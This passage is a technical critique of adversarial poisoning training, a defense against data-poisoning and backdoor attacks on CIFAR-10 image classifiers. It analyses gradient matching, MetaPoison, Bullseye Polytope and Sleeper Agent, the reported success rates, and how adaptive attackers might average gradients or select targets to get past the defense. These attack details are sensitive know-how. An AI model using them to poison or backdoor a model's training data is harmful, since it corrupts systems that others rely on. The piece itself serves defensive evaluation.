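The adversarial label exists only in steps 3 and 4. By the time the network learns anything, the surrogate birds have the label "bird" again and the altered dogs still have the label "dog". If $P$ is the set of simulated poisons and $Q$ the set of surrogate targets, the update for gradient matching is

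$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{n}\Big[ \sum_{i \in P} \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i) + \sum_{j \in Q} \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x_j,\, y_j) \Big]$$

The program discards the poisons after this step and crafts new ones for the next batch.

The first sum is a real poisoning step, which the recipe has steered to push the model toward classifying the surrogate targets as the adversarial class. The defender still takes this step, but the second sum pushes the model back toward the targets' true classes.

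How well does the second sum repair the damage? Consider again a last layer with two features and the classes dog and bird. A bird with features $(3, 4)$ has a 10% probability of being a dog, and a poisoned dog picture with features $(4, 3)$ has a 60% probability. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the gradients added together, two training steps change the bird's probability of being a dog as follows:

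| Images in the batch | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison only | 10% | 43% | 53% |
| Poison and the bird, with its true label | 10% | 31% | 15% |

Including the bird doesn't help much in the first step, because the network already gives its correct class a probability of 90% and the bird's gradient is therefore small. After that step the probability is lower, so the bird's gradient is larger, and the second step undoes most of the damage. But only a bird in the training batch gets this correction. The defender doesn't have the photograph that is the real target, so the target goes uncorrected, like the bird in the upper row. Repairing the surrogate targets is useful only if it also changes the network in a way that helps images outside the training set.

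### Making gradient matching affordable

*Witches' Brew* can run 250 updates because it prepares only one set of poisons. The defender needs a new set for each of about 15,600 batches, so running 250 updates per set would require nearly four million in total. Each update requires differentiating the network's parameter gradient again with respect to the pixels.

Geiping and colleagues make three changes. The program uses the current, half-trained network instead of a separately trained clean one. It makes 5 updates to the poisons instead of 250, which reduces the total to about 78,000. It chooses the most common label among the images it is about to poison as the adversarial label.

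Using the current network avoids training another one, and it also gives the defender an advantage over a real attacker. A real attacker has to finalize the poisons before training starts, so they must still work after $\theta$ has changed, and they must survive random cropping and flipping. A simulated poison only has to work at the present $\theta$, for one step. This probably partly explains why five updates are enough, although a match after five updates will usually be less close than one after 250.

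The program takes the most common label as the adversarial label to imitate the real attack, in which all the poisons come from the adversarial class. A random batch contains images of every class, so if the program chose the label at random, few of the simulated poisons would have it. Choosing the most common label maximizes how many do.

The workshop version uses $s = 0.75$ against all targeted attacks and $s = 0.5$ against all backdoors. A higher $s$ gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy.

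### A batch of 128 images

With $s = 0.75$, a batch of 128 images splits, on average, into 96 simulated poisons and 32 surrogate targets. Each image is assigned at random, so the number of poisons varies, mostly between 86 and 106. Over 40 passes, each training image serves as a poison about 30 times and as a surrogate target about 10 times.

CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so the 96 poisons include 9.6 images of each class on average. The most common class will have more by chance, typically 14 or 15. Suppose it is "dog", with 14 images. The program now alters all 96 images so that training on them would push the 32 surrogate targets toward "dog".

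About 3 of these 32 images are already dogs. Their "adversarial" label is the true one, so the attack helps the network classify them correctly. The other 29 or so do test the defense. They come from nine different classes, whereas a real attacker concentrates on one image.

The remaining 82 poisons have labels such as "cat" or "truck", and the network will learn from them under those labels. They can still contribute to the attack, though less than the dogs can. Suppose that only the last layer learns and that the network is certain that the target is a bird. From the formula for a last layer's gradient, a step on a poison moves the target toward "dog" and away from "bird" in proportion to

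$$(p - e_y)\cdot(e_{\text{bird}} - e_{\text{dog}})$$

where $p$ contains the network's probabilities for the poison, $y$ is the poison's own label, and $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 for that label and 0 elsewhere. The full effect also includes a factor for how similar the poison's features are to the target's.

For a dog picture that the network considers 60% dog, 30% bird and 10% cat, the product is $0.3 - 0.6 + 1 = 0.7$. For a cat picture that it considers 60% cat, 30% bird and 10% dog, the product is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. Training on the cat picture teaches the network that something birdlike is not a bird, which reduces the target's score for "bird" but does nothing to make "dog" the answer.

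The simulated attack is therefore much larger than the real one. It poisons three quarters of the batch, while a real attacker with a budget of 1% supplies one or two images. But it is also cruder, because most of its poisons have labels that a real attacker would have avoided. Each simulated poison is used for only one update, while the attacker's 500 images appear in all 40 passes.

### How closely the algorithm follows the formula

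The algorithm only approximates its objective, because five updates don't find the best poisons. The network therefore trains against a weaker attack than the formula specifies. Ordinary adversarial training has the same limitation but still works in practice.

The formula also gives its two terms equal weight, whereas the algorithm averages over the batch. At $s = 0.75$, the simulated poisons make up three quarters of the average and the surrogate targets one quarter. Raising $s$ therefore strengthens the simulated attack and leaves fewer correctly labeled targets to counter it.

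There is a larger gap between the formula and the defender's original goal. In a real attack, the poisons change the network, and the changed network then misclassifies the target. The formula uses the same $\theta$ for poison and target, so the target's loss doesn't reflect any damage that the poison will do. A closer imitation would first take a training step on the poisons alone, much as *MetaPoison* does for the attacker, and then penalize the network for errors on the targets. In the algorithm, the damage shows up in the loss only with the next batch, when the network misclassifies some of the other surrogate targets.

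The formula also averages over targets, although a real attacker chooses one. Ordinary adversarial training averages over images too, but its attacker chooses only the perturbation, which the inner maximization covers. A poisoner can also choose an unusual bird that is hard for the network to classify, or a pair of classes that are easy to confuse. Geiping and colleagues note that poisoning attacks generally work better between related classes. Their simulation doesn't select for such classes, and their tests use randomly chosen targets, so the defense could do well on average and still give weak protection to the targets an attacker would prefer.

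The defense may still work, but the formula can't guarantee that it will, so Geiping and colleagues have good reason to rely on experiments.

### Why correct labels are not enough

A simple calculation shows what those experiments would have to find if the defense works. It is an illustration, and no actual network is this simple. Suppose that the features are frozen and that $n_p$ poisons with the adversarial label have exactly the same features as $n_t$ surrogate targets with their correct label. The last layer sees only the features, so it has to give all these images the same probability $q$ for the adversarial label. Assume that it is free to choose $q$ without regard to the other training images, and that the correct label gets the rest. The total loss is then

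$$-n_p \log q - n_t \log(1 - q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $n_p/q = n_t/(1-q)$, and hence

$$q = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_t}$$

With 3 poisons for every surrogate target, as in the split at $s = 0.75$, the adversarial labels would outnumber the correct labels on the surrogate targets, and the network would learn to predict the adversarial label with 75% probability.

The real target is harder to protect because it isn't in the training set, so $n_t = 0$ and $q = 1$ no matter how few poisons the attacker has planted. Training the last layer on thousands of other correctly labeled birds makes no difference as long as they lie elsewhere in feature space. If adversarial poisoning training protects a target outside the training set, it must do so by changing the features.

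This could happen in two ways. The network might learn features in which a slightly altered dog no longer resembles a bird, so that the attacker can't move the poison close to the target within the bound. Or it might learn features in which the target lies close to many ordinary birds. A poison near the target is then also near these birds, which count toward $n_t$. With 1 poison and 19 clean birds in one spot, $q$ is only 5%.

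The defense might also work by weakening the real poisons directly, without making the network any more robust. When the program turns a real poison into a simulated one, which happens to each real poison in about 30 of the 40 passes, it changes pixels that the attacker had tuned. In *Witches' Brew*, random cropping and flipping alone spoiled most poisons when the attacker had not prepared for them.

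### What happens to the features

Geiping and colleagues plotted the features to look for changes in them. Each plot in the workshop version uses a target from one class and gradient-matching poisons from another. Two axes show the features of both classes projected onto a plane, and a third shows the network's confidence. They made these plots for an undefended and a defended network, each trained once on clean data and once on poisoned data.

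In the undefended network, the poisons cluster on the side opposite the target and don't collide with it. The target moves far in feature space, and the decision boundary shifts so that the target falls into the adversarial class. This is expected when the victim trains every layer, because the attack can then move the target as well as the boundary.

The defended network looks much the same with and without the poisons. In the full paper's figures, Geiping and colleagues find that the poisons no longer gather around the target, and that the network treats any poisons near the target like mislabeled members of the target's class. In the running example, the network classifies such a poison as a bird, although it is a picture of a dog labeled "dog".

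The objective's first term penalizes the network for every poison that it doesn't classify according to its label. Yet here the network protects the target by misclassifying some of these poisons, which increases the loss. That fits the second possibility in the calculation above, where the poison has landed among many real bird images whose combined effect on training outweighs its own. It also suggests that the defense works partly by making the network less likely to bend its decision boundary around a few odd images.

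The workshop version reports a possibly related side effect: a defended network is generally less overconfident in its predictions on clean data, whether or not the training data contained real poisons. An image that the network classifies with near certainty produces almost no gradient, so late in ordinary training a few poisons with doubtful labels can account for a large share of what the network still learns. If the clean images keep producing gradients, the poisons' share is smaller. Geiping and colleagues don't test this explanation.

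Each of these pictures covers one target and one trained network, so it can show that a mechanism operated in that network but not how often it operates in general. The projection can also mislead, because two points that coincide on the plane may be far apart in the other 510 of a ResNet-18's 512 feature dimensions. Heights are hard to interpret because the full paper's caption and text give conflicting descriptions of the vertical axis, which the workshop version's caption describes as the confidence in the target's original class.

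A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the features change. Geiping and colleagues consider a developer who trains a network with the defense and releases it, and a user who retrains only the last layer, without simulated poisons. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 90% or more for targeted attacks in the workshop version's tests against undefended networks in the transfer setting. The user never altered the attacker's poisons, so the defense can't have worked by disrupting them, and most of the protection must have come from the developer's frozen features.

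## Tests in which the simulated and the real recipe are the same

The defender's most favorable case is an attacker who uses the recipe that the defender simulated, so if the defense failed here, there would be little point in trying it on other recipes. Geiping and colleagues ran this test with six recipes, mostly under the same conditions. The victim trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes, the attacker may alter 500 images by up to $\varepsilon = 16$, and the defender simulates poisons with $s = 0.75$.

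The attacker updates the pixels 240 times, compared with the defender's five times per batch, and allows for random cropping and flipping when crafting the poisons. With few exceptions, the researchers used the same 20 combinations of target, adversarial label and random starting values for every recipe, so a recipe can't look weak merely because its targets were harder.

They also adjusted some of the recipes. The original Poison Frogs attack only penalizes large pixel changes, and they replaced the penalty with a hard limit of $\varepsilon$, which worked at least as well. To save computation, they ran gradient matching from one random start instead of eight, which probably weakens the attack slightly. In the transfer setting, they also compared gradients by squared distance, which requires their lengths to match too, instead of by angle, because matching the angle works poorly when only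 one layer learns.

| Recipe, attacked and simulated | Setting | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100% | 15% |
| Gradient matching (squared distance) | Transfer | 95% | 0% |
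| Convex Polytope | Transfer, features from CIFAR-100 | 90% | 40% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.6% | 24.8% |

The defense cuts the success rate by more than half in every row. The workshop version has slightly different figures for two of the tests, with the rate falling from 75% to 0% for Bullseye Polytope in fine-tuning and from 64% to 11% for MetaPoison. The tests of the three recipes with the highest remaining rates in their settings also departed most from the common design.

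### MetaPoison, Convex Polytope and the hidden trigger

Geiping and colleagues downloaded ten sets of poisons that MetaPoison's creators had published, each meant to make a network classify one particular bird photograph as a dog. The poisons' perturbations are bounded by $\varepsilon = 8$, plus a slight color shift. These sets are older than the defense, so nobody had tuned them to get around it, yet some of the attacks still succeeded. The defense's simulation may have been too crude. It looked two training steps ahead, as the real attack does, but used only the current network, while MetaPoison's creators had used 24 surrogates at different stages of training.

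The 69.5% is also hard to interpret. Ten targets with one trained network each could only give a multiple of 10%, so this figure must be an average over something more, and the paper doesn't explain what. The two versions of the paper agree closely, which is reassuring because the full paper trains for 40 passes without random cropping and flipping, while the workshop version trains for 80 passes with both.

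The Convex Polytope recipe is sensitive to the details of training, so the researchers built a setting in which it works. The frozen network had learned its features from CIFAR-100, and the victim trained the last layer for only ten passes. The printed error margins fit ten trials rather than 20, which would mean the attack succeeded nine times without the defense and four times with it. This is the defense's weakest result against any targeted attack, and it appears only in an appendix of the full paper. There were too few trials and too many changes to tell whether the recipe or the setting caused the weak result.

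For the hidden trigger backdoor, the attacker altered 2,500 images instead of 500. The defender simulates the same recipe but can't know the trigger, so the training program draws random patches in its place. The workshop version uses $s = 0.5$ in this test.

The remaining 24.8% success rate is an average over backdoors that differed a lot. The paper gives a standard error of 6.8 percentage points. If this was calculated in the usual way over 20 trials, the individual success rates had a standard deviation of about 30 points. Rates that average 25% can only vary that much if at least one is 60% or higher, so at least one backdoor still worked on most of the triggered images, while many others must have rarely worked. Oddly, the workshop version reports much better protection against this attack when the defender simulates gradient matching instead.

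### Why the transfer setting is harder to defend

Apart from MetaPoison, all the attacks that still succeeded did so in the transfer setting. Geiping and colleagues consider this setting difficult for robust training in general, because the defender controls only the last layer. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 of the roughly 11 million parameters. Simulating poisons while training that layer can't change the features, so any protection in them has to come from the base network, which the defender trained earlier.

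When the feature extractor is frozen, the attacker can check exactly where each poison falls in feature space, so a much larger share of the poisons contributes to the attack than in training from scratch.

Suppose the attacker gives all 500 poisoned dogs the same features as the target bird. By the earlier calculation with $q = n_p/(n_p + n_t)$, the last layer will then classify the target as a dog unless at least 500 real training birds, a tenth of the class, also have those features. If only 40 poisons had them, 40 birds would be enough.

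The measurements are weaker evidence for this than the argument is. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in none of 20 trials in fine-tuning and in two of 20 in transfer. If the defense were equally good in both settings and two attacks out of 40 succeeded, both successes would be in the same setting almost half the time by chance. Gradient matching failed in all 20 transfer trials, so defending in transfer isn't hopeless.

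### Releasing a defended network

In the test described earlier, a developer releases a defended network, and a user retrains its last layer without simulated poisons. If this works in practice, the developer does the slow training once, and everyone who builds on the network benefits.

Geiping and colleagues ran the test with Bullseye Polytope. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials when neither the developer nor the user defended, in four of 20 when only the developer did, and in two of 20 when both did. They conclude that robustness is a property of the model itself and that releasing models trained this way may be attractive.

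That seems right for this test, but the user here retrains the last layer on CIFAR-10, the same dataset the developer used to train the base network. People who download a network usually want it for other images, and the defended features may not protect those nearly as well. The Convex Polytope test came closest to this situation because its features came from CIFAR-100, and 40% of its attacks succeeded even though the defender kept simulating poisons.

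### What 0 out of 20 means

If an attack succeeds in 18 of 20 trials without the defense and in none with it, there is no serious doubt that the defense works. If the defense made no difference, a split like that would occur by chance about twice in a billion tries. The long-run share of attacks that would get through the defense is much less certain.

Suppose the true success rate against a defended network is $r$. The probability of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1 - r)^n$. The usual way to bound $r$ is to find the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

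$$(1 - r)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 20$ this gives the bound of about 14% mentioned earlier. A defense that lets through one attack in eight would stop all 20 about 7% of the time. The same one-sided bound is 28% for two successes out of 20, 34% for three and 40% for four. So the true rate for Poison Frogs could be anywhere from a few percent to a third, and the rate for the released network could be higher still.

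Geiping and colleagues' error margins don't convey this well. For most rows they give the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/20}$, where $p$ is the measured rate. At 0% or 100% this formula gives zero, which would suggest certainty, so they instead print what they call a worst-case estimate of 5.59%. That number equals $0.25/\sqrt{20}$, which looks like a mistake, because the largest possible standard error for 20 trials is $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or 11.2%. It doesn't affect the success rates, but it makes the 0% results look about twice as certain as they are.

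Using the same 20 trials for each recipe makes the recipes easier to compare, but it also means the rows of the table don't add up to a large sample. If those 20 targets happened to be easy to protect, the defense would look better than it is in every row.

Even with a perfect defense, the expected attack success rate is slightly above zero. A network with 88% clean accuracy misclassifies about 12% of ordinary test images. If it spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will give a random target the adversarial label about 1.3% of the time without any poison. This hardly matters with 20 trials, but a much larger test would probably count a few successes that the poison didn't cause.

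### Later tests by other researchers

Yang et al. and Liu et al. are the same three researchers. Each of their papers presents a new method and also tests the defense against gradient matching, and both report an attack success rate of 0% at $s = 0.75$. This result is somewhat more credible because the researchers had an interest in showing that their own methods were better.

Yang and colleagues tested the defense on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 that the creators of gradient matching published, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and a budget of 1%. After 40 passes over the training data, the attack succeeded on 25% of the sets without a defense and on none with adversarial poisoning training. These are new runs, since the bound, the number of sets and the running times, which Yang and colleagues measured on their own hardware, all differ from those of Geiping and colleagues.

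For 0 successes out of 100, the formula gives an upper bound of 3%. Most of the improvement over 14% comes from using a weaker attack. The attack failed on 75 of the 100 sets even without a defense, so those sets provide little evidence of what the defense can stop. For the share of otherwise successful attacks that would get past the defense, the relevant count is closer to 0 out of 25, which allows for a share of up to 11%. This comparison is rough, because different random starting values would have produced a somewhat different 25. The poisons were also ready-made, so the attacker could not craft them on a defended surrogate.

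A second comparison in the same paper, at $\varepsilon = 16$, shows 90% success undefended and 0% defended, but it shouldn't count as a replication because at least some of its figures are probably copies. The undefended figures match those of Geiping and colleagues, and the clean accuracy at $s = 0.75$ is the same 87.97% that Yang and colleagues report for the $\varepsilon = 8$ sets. New runs on different poisons would almost certainly have given a slightly different number.

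Liu and colleagues generated 20 new poisoned sets with $\varepsilon = 16$ and trained for 80 passes instead of 40. The attack succeeded on 75% of the sets without a defense and on none with $s = 0.75$. The longer training and their own running times indicate that these are also new runs. Their attacker knows the type of network the victim uses, but they don't mention a surrogate trained with the defense, so in that respect their test was probably easier than the original. Their error margins for success rates are too small. For a rate of 10%, they report 2.0 points, but the standard formula gives 6.7.

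Without the defense, 18, 25 and 15 attacks succeeded in the three tests, and with it none did. If the tests were independent and their attacks equally hard to stop, they could be pooled, and zero out of 58 would put the share of attacks that get through below about 5%. Neither assumption quite holds. Poisons with $\varepsilon = 8$ should be easier to stop, two of the tests come from the same researchers, and Liu and colleagues may have reused some of the original targets. Still, the three tests together are considerably stronger evidence than the original 20 trials that the defense stops nearly all gradient-matching attacks on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

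There is much less evidence for other networks and datasets. Yang and colleagues ran one test on TinyImageNet, with a VGG network trained from scratch and ten sets of Bullseye Polytope poisons. The success rate fell from 40% to 0% at $s = 0.5$, but only four attacks had worked to begin with, and they don't specify which recipe the defender simulated.

None of these papers tests adversarial poisoning training against gradient matching for more than 80 passes, the length Liu and colleagues used. On the 100 sets with $\varepsilon = 8$, going from 40 to 200 passes raised the attack's success rate against undefended models from 25% to 45%. Yang and colleagues warn that a defense that holds for 40 passes may not hold for 200, but they considered adversarial poisoning training too slow to test at that length.

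Gradient matching remains effective in longer training. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that it succeeded in 95% of trials against undefended networks after 200 passes at $\varepsilon = 16$. In the transfer setting, they measured only 25% for feature collision at the same bound, far below the 100% that Geiping and colleagues report for their version of Poison Frogs. An attack's strength therefore depends heavily on the setup, and the defense was tested against an unusually strong version of feature collision.

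Han and colleagues compared their method, which filters out suspected poisons, with four other defenses against these attacks, but not with adversarial poisoning training. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), which reconstructs images to remove the poison, also tests against gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope. It compares its defense with JPEG compression and the methods of Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. A brief search found no re-test of adversarial poisoning training published in 2025 or 2026.

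## Poison recipes not seen in training, and attackers who know the defense

If attackers could get around adversarial poisoning training just by switching recipes, its success against the simulated recipe would be of little use.

### Four ways to depart from the simulation

The simulation has an objective $L_{\text{adv}}$ and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes. A real attack can depart from the defender's tests in four ways:

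- The attacker uses a new recipe, which minimizes a different objective within the same set $\mathcal{S}$.
- The attacker has a larger budget. The simulation itself has no budget, but most of the tests so far allowed the attacker 1% of the data.
- The attacker uses a larger bound $\varepsilon' > \varepsilon$, so that real poisons can lie outside $\mathcal{S}$.
- The attacker makes a different kind of alteration, such as a visible patch or a shift in color, which a limit on each pixel doesn't describe well.

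A defense could cope with one of these changes and fail on another. Most of the evidence concerns new recipes.

### Simulating only gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues trained networks against simulated gradient matching, which they call the strongest attack, and then attacked those networks with four other recipes. The table compares the results with those for a defender who simulates the same recipe the attacker uses.

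| Attacker's recipe | Setting | Undefended | Defender simulates the same recipe | Defender simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |

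The defense clearly works against recipes it didn't simulate, but how well is less certain because some of these tests were even smaller than the earlier ones. The error margin for the 8.3% figure fits one successful attack in 12 trials, and MetaPoison's 10% fits one in ten. At 95% confidence, the true attack success rates could be as high as 34% and 39%, respectively.

In three of the five rows, simulating gradient matching worked better than simulating the attacker's own recipe. For Poison Frogs this could easily be luck. If both tests had 20 trials and the two defenses were equally good, all three successful attacks would occur in the same-recipe test about one time in nine. The difference for the hidden trigger backdoor is harder to dismiss as luck, since it is about three times the standard error of the larger figure.

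The split probability could explain part of that difference. In the workshop version, Geiping and colleagues used $s = 0.5$ when they simulated the backdoor itself. If they kept $s = 0.75$ when they simulated gradient matching, that network also trained on more simulated poisons.

Another possible explanation is how the base network was trained. In the transfer setting, much of the protection comes from features that the defender trained earlier, when all the layers were learning. Feature collision barely works on a network at that stage, so simulating it then may not change the features much, whereas gradient matching is effective. If this guess is right, a defender who releases a base network should simulate the recipe that works best while the features are forming, even if users will later face a different one. Testing the guess would require varying the simulated recipe separately at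 each stage.

The table omits Convex Polytope, which succeeded against the defense in 40% of trials. With only about ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 70%. The defender was probably simulating Convex Polytope itself, because the workshop version lists the 40% in a column whose other figures reappear in the full paper as same-recipe results. If so, the defense failed against a recipe it had trained on, which is an easier test than generalizing to a new one, and the result doesn't show whether simulating gradient matching would have done better.

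### How different the recipes really are

Geiping and colleagues explain the results by analogy with test-time attacks, where training against a strong attack usually protects a network against weaker ones too. At test time, a network that withstands the worst permitted change withstands all the others, however the attacker found them. The same argument would work for poisoning if the defender could simulate the worst set of poisons and the whole training run that follows. But the simulation minimizes a substitute objective for a single training step. Poisons that score badly on that objective might still succeed over 15,600 steps, so the analogy makes protection against other recipes plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

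A more specific explanation is that the recipes resemble one another. When only the last layer learns, the feature-based recipes also align the poisons' gradients with the target's, as the earlier derivation showed. MetaPoison looks like an exception because it simulates the victim's training. But suppose it looked only one step ahead. For a small learning rate $\alpha$, the adversarial loss after that step is approximately

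$$L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta) \big\rangle$$

The poisons affect only the second term, through the training gradient, so to lower the loss the attacker must increase the inner product of the two gradients. Gradient matching does the same, except that it also divides by the gradients' lengths. MetaPoison itself simulates two training steps and averages over 24 networks, so the approximation captures only part of it.

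All four recipes in the table therefore share much of gradient matching's objective. Each also limits how much each pixel can change, although MetaPoison adds a color shift. The tests show that the defense protects against attacks similar to the one it simulates, which is useful but narrower than the term "unseen attack" suggests.

The defense's failures fit this explanation. When the defense simulated gradient matching, none of the targeted attacks succeeded in the transfer setting, where the objectives overlap most. The two recorded attack successes came in fine-tuning and in training from scratch, where the objectives overlap less, but two successes are too few to support much of a conclusion.

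Gradient matching is the strongest attack against undefended ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, but it isn't necessarily the hardest to stop. Liu and colleagues' defense, which adds noise to the training images and doesn't simulate any recipe, stopped all their gradient-matching attacks. However, 20% of MetaPoison attacks still succeeded, as did 30% of Poison Frogs and 35% of Bullseye Polytope attacks in the transfer setting. Adversarial poisoning training did better against these three recipes while simulating only gradient matching, so simulation may protect more broadly than noise. The comparison isn't quite fair for the transfer attacks, because Geiping and colleagues had also defended the base network, while Liu and colleagues apparently started from an ordinary one.

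### More poisons and larger changes

To test larger budgets, Geiping and colleagues let the attacker alter up to 10% of CIFAR-10. All the poisons come from the adversarial class, so at 10% the attacker has altered all 5,000 dog images in the training set. A batch of 128 then contains about 13 real poisons instead of one or two. The paper reports the success rates only in a plot, which makes them hard to compare with other results.

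By the earlier calculation, offsetting 40 effective poisons takes at least 40 ordinary birds with the same features. If the attacker used 5,000 poisons and 8% were still effective, both numbers would rise to 400.

In undefended networks, each additional poison helps the attacker less. Souri and colleagues found that Sleeper Agent succeeded on 49.76% of triggered images with 100 poisons, 72.48% with 250 and 85.27% with 500. The attack also worked when they drew poisons from all ten classes instead of one, succeeding on 41.90% of triggered images at a budget of 1% and 66.51% at 3%. An attacker who draws from every class could alter more than 10% of the dataset, although few outsiders would control that much of it.

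A larger bound $\varepsilon$ is a more realistic worry, since someone who plants images on the web doesn't have to stay within the bound the defender guessed. Geiping and colleagues don't test an attacker whose bound exceeds the one in the simulation. MetaPoison's bound of 8 was half the defender's.

A simplified feature shows what could go wrong. Suppose the feature is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ of the pixel values. The attacker shifts it most by changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which moves the feature by

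$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose the defense makes the weights small enough that, at $\varepsilon = 16$, an altered dog image moves only 80% of the way to the target bird image. At $\varepsilon = 20$, the same attack reaches the target. Real features aren't linear, but a defense could likewise work well up to the bound it simulates and much worse just above it.

Attack success against undefended networks rises steeply with the bound $\varepsilon$. Sleeper Agent succeeded 37.32% of the time at $\varepsilon = 8$, 63.31% at 12 and 85.27% at 16. For gradient matching, Liu and colleagues measured 50% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 75% at 16. The defender could simulate a larger $\varepsilon$ to be safe, but this would probably reduce clean accuracy.

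Some attacks don't set a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The original feature-collision recipe penalizes the total squared change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot if it leaves most of the others alone. Yang and colleagues kept this penalty in their tests because a hard limit of 8 would have weakened the attack too much, but they tested this version only against their own defense. Visible patches differ even more from the simulated poisons, and Geiping and colleagues found that protection against one type of patch did not carry over to others.

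### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attacker knows how the defender trains and designs poisons to exploit that defense, which the attackers discussed so far did not necessarily do. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defenses and found that researchers almost never test them against adaptive attackers. They also re-tested some of the defenses on harder datasets and against stealthier and adaptive attacks, and the defenses did substantially worse than their creators had reported.

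Geiping and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. Their workshop version reports that the defense is extremely effective against gradient-matching poisons crafted on an ordinary network. They discount this result because most changes to the training, even a different learning rate, would also disrupt such poisons. The best attack they found, described earlier, uses a surrogate with the same defense and settings as the victim, which lets the attacker estimate the target's gradient or features more accurately. They used adaptive attacks wherever possible, but not for MetaPoison, where they used ready-made poisons.

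This attacker is unrealistically strong in one respect, since an outsider would rarely know the victim's type of network, let alone the split probability or the learning rate. Even without a defense, Sleeper Agent works much better when the attacker knows the type of network, as does gradient matching. Souri and colleagues measured 75.15% success against VGG11 with poisons crafted on VGG11, but 31.96% with poisons crafted on a ResNet-18.

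Geiping and colleagues also tried a more direct adaptation, in which the attacker runs the defender's simulation while crafting the poisons, to find ones that still work after the defender has altered them. A similar approach had worked well against random cropping and flipping, but here it weakened the attack. They attribute this to gradient masking, meaning that the attacker can no longer use gradients to find pixel changes that would improve the poisons.

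Masked gradients make good poisons hard to find, but good poisons may still exist. As an invented example, suppose the defender's random alterations add normally distributed noise to each gradient, and for some pixel the noise is ten times as large as the useful signal. A single gradient then gives the right direction only 54% of the time. An attacker who averages 400 gradients reduces the noise by a factor of 20 and gets the direction right about 98% of the time. With 240 updates to the pixels, this would take 96,000 simulated attacks, about six times as many as the defender runs while training one network. That is a lot of computation, but a determined attacker could do it. The masking may have another cause, but in this example an attack can fail for lack of computation even though the network is vulnerable.

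In general, any attack that a researcher tries is only one set of poisons $\hat{\delta}$ out of all those the attacker is allowed to use:

$$\text{success}(\hat{\delta}) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}}\; \text{success}(\delta)$$

A successful attack proves that the defense can fail, but an unsuccessful one shows only that the worst-case damage is at least zero, which was already known. Repeating the same attack only makes the estimate of that attack's damage more precise. Failed attacks become persuasive evidence for a defense when many people with different ideas have tried hard to break it. Ordinary adversarial training seemed to limit the damage from availability attacks until *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* introduced an attack designed to defeat it, which reduced accuracy seven times as much as earlier attacks.

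Small tests of adaptive attacks are easy to misread. When Liu and colleagues adapted Sleeper Agent to the random noise in their own defense, its success rate rose from 21.52% to 31.05%, with error margins of 8.39 and 9.45 points. These margins are so wide that the data fit a true increase of 19 points about as well as no increase. Yet because the two rates are within each other's margins, the paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't succeed.

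The average success rate can also understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve. Someone who wants any one of several photographs misclassified can test the attack on a defended surrogate and use only the poisons that work. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. With 20 candidate photographs, the chance that at least one attack works is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Results on the surrogate wouldn't perfectly predict results on the victim's network, so the real advantage would be smaller. The published tests don't measure this advantage because they choose targets at random.

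### The missing test against Sleeper Agent

Sleeper Agent, which plants a hidden trigger in networks trained from scratch, would be the most informative attack to try next against adversarial poisoning training. Three of its creators, Fowl, Goldblum and Goldstein, had worked on the defense a few months earlier. Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent against nine other defenses, but not against adversarial poisoning training. Yang and colleagues tested only their own defense against Sleeper Agent. Liu and colleagues compared their defense with eight others against the attack. They left out adversarial poisoning training, although they included it in their comparison for gradient matching.

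The defense may well work against Sleeper Agent, which minimizes the same cosine objective that the defender simulates. Simulating gradient matching also nearly eliminated the older hidden trigger backdoor, but that test was in the transfer setting. When Souri and colleagues tried the older backdoor on an undefended ResNet-18 trained from scratch, it succeeded on only 3.50% of triggered images, so testing a defense against it in that setting would show little.

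Sleeper Agent also improves on the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues used as an attack. It retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data several times and can craft the poisons on several surrogates at once. With a single surrogate and no retraining, the attack succeeded on 63.49% of triggered images. Four surrogates raised this to 74.81%, and also retraining them raised it to 88.45%. An adaptive attacker could use the same methods with surrogates trained with the defense. The training would take longer, but the attacker has to do it only once for each set of poisons.

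A defense can stop gradient matching and still often fail against Sleeper Agent. Liu and colleagues tested two other defenses, one version of Yang and colleagues' and one version of their own. Both reduced gradient matching's success rate to 0%, but Sleeper Agent still succeeded on 23.93% of triggered images against the first and 21.52% against the second.

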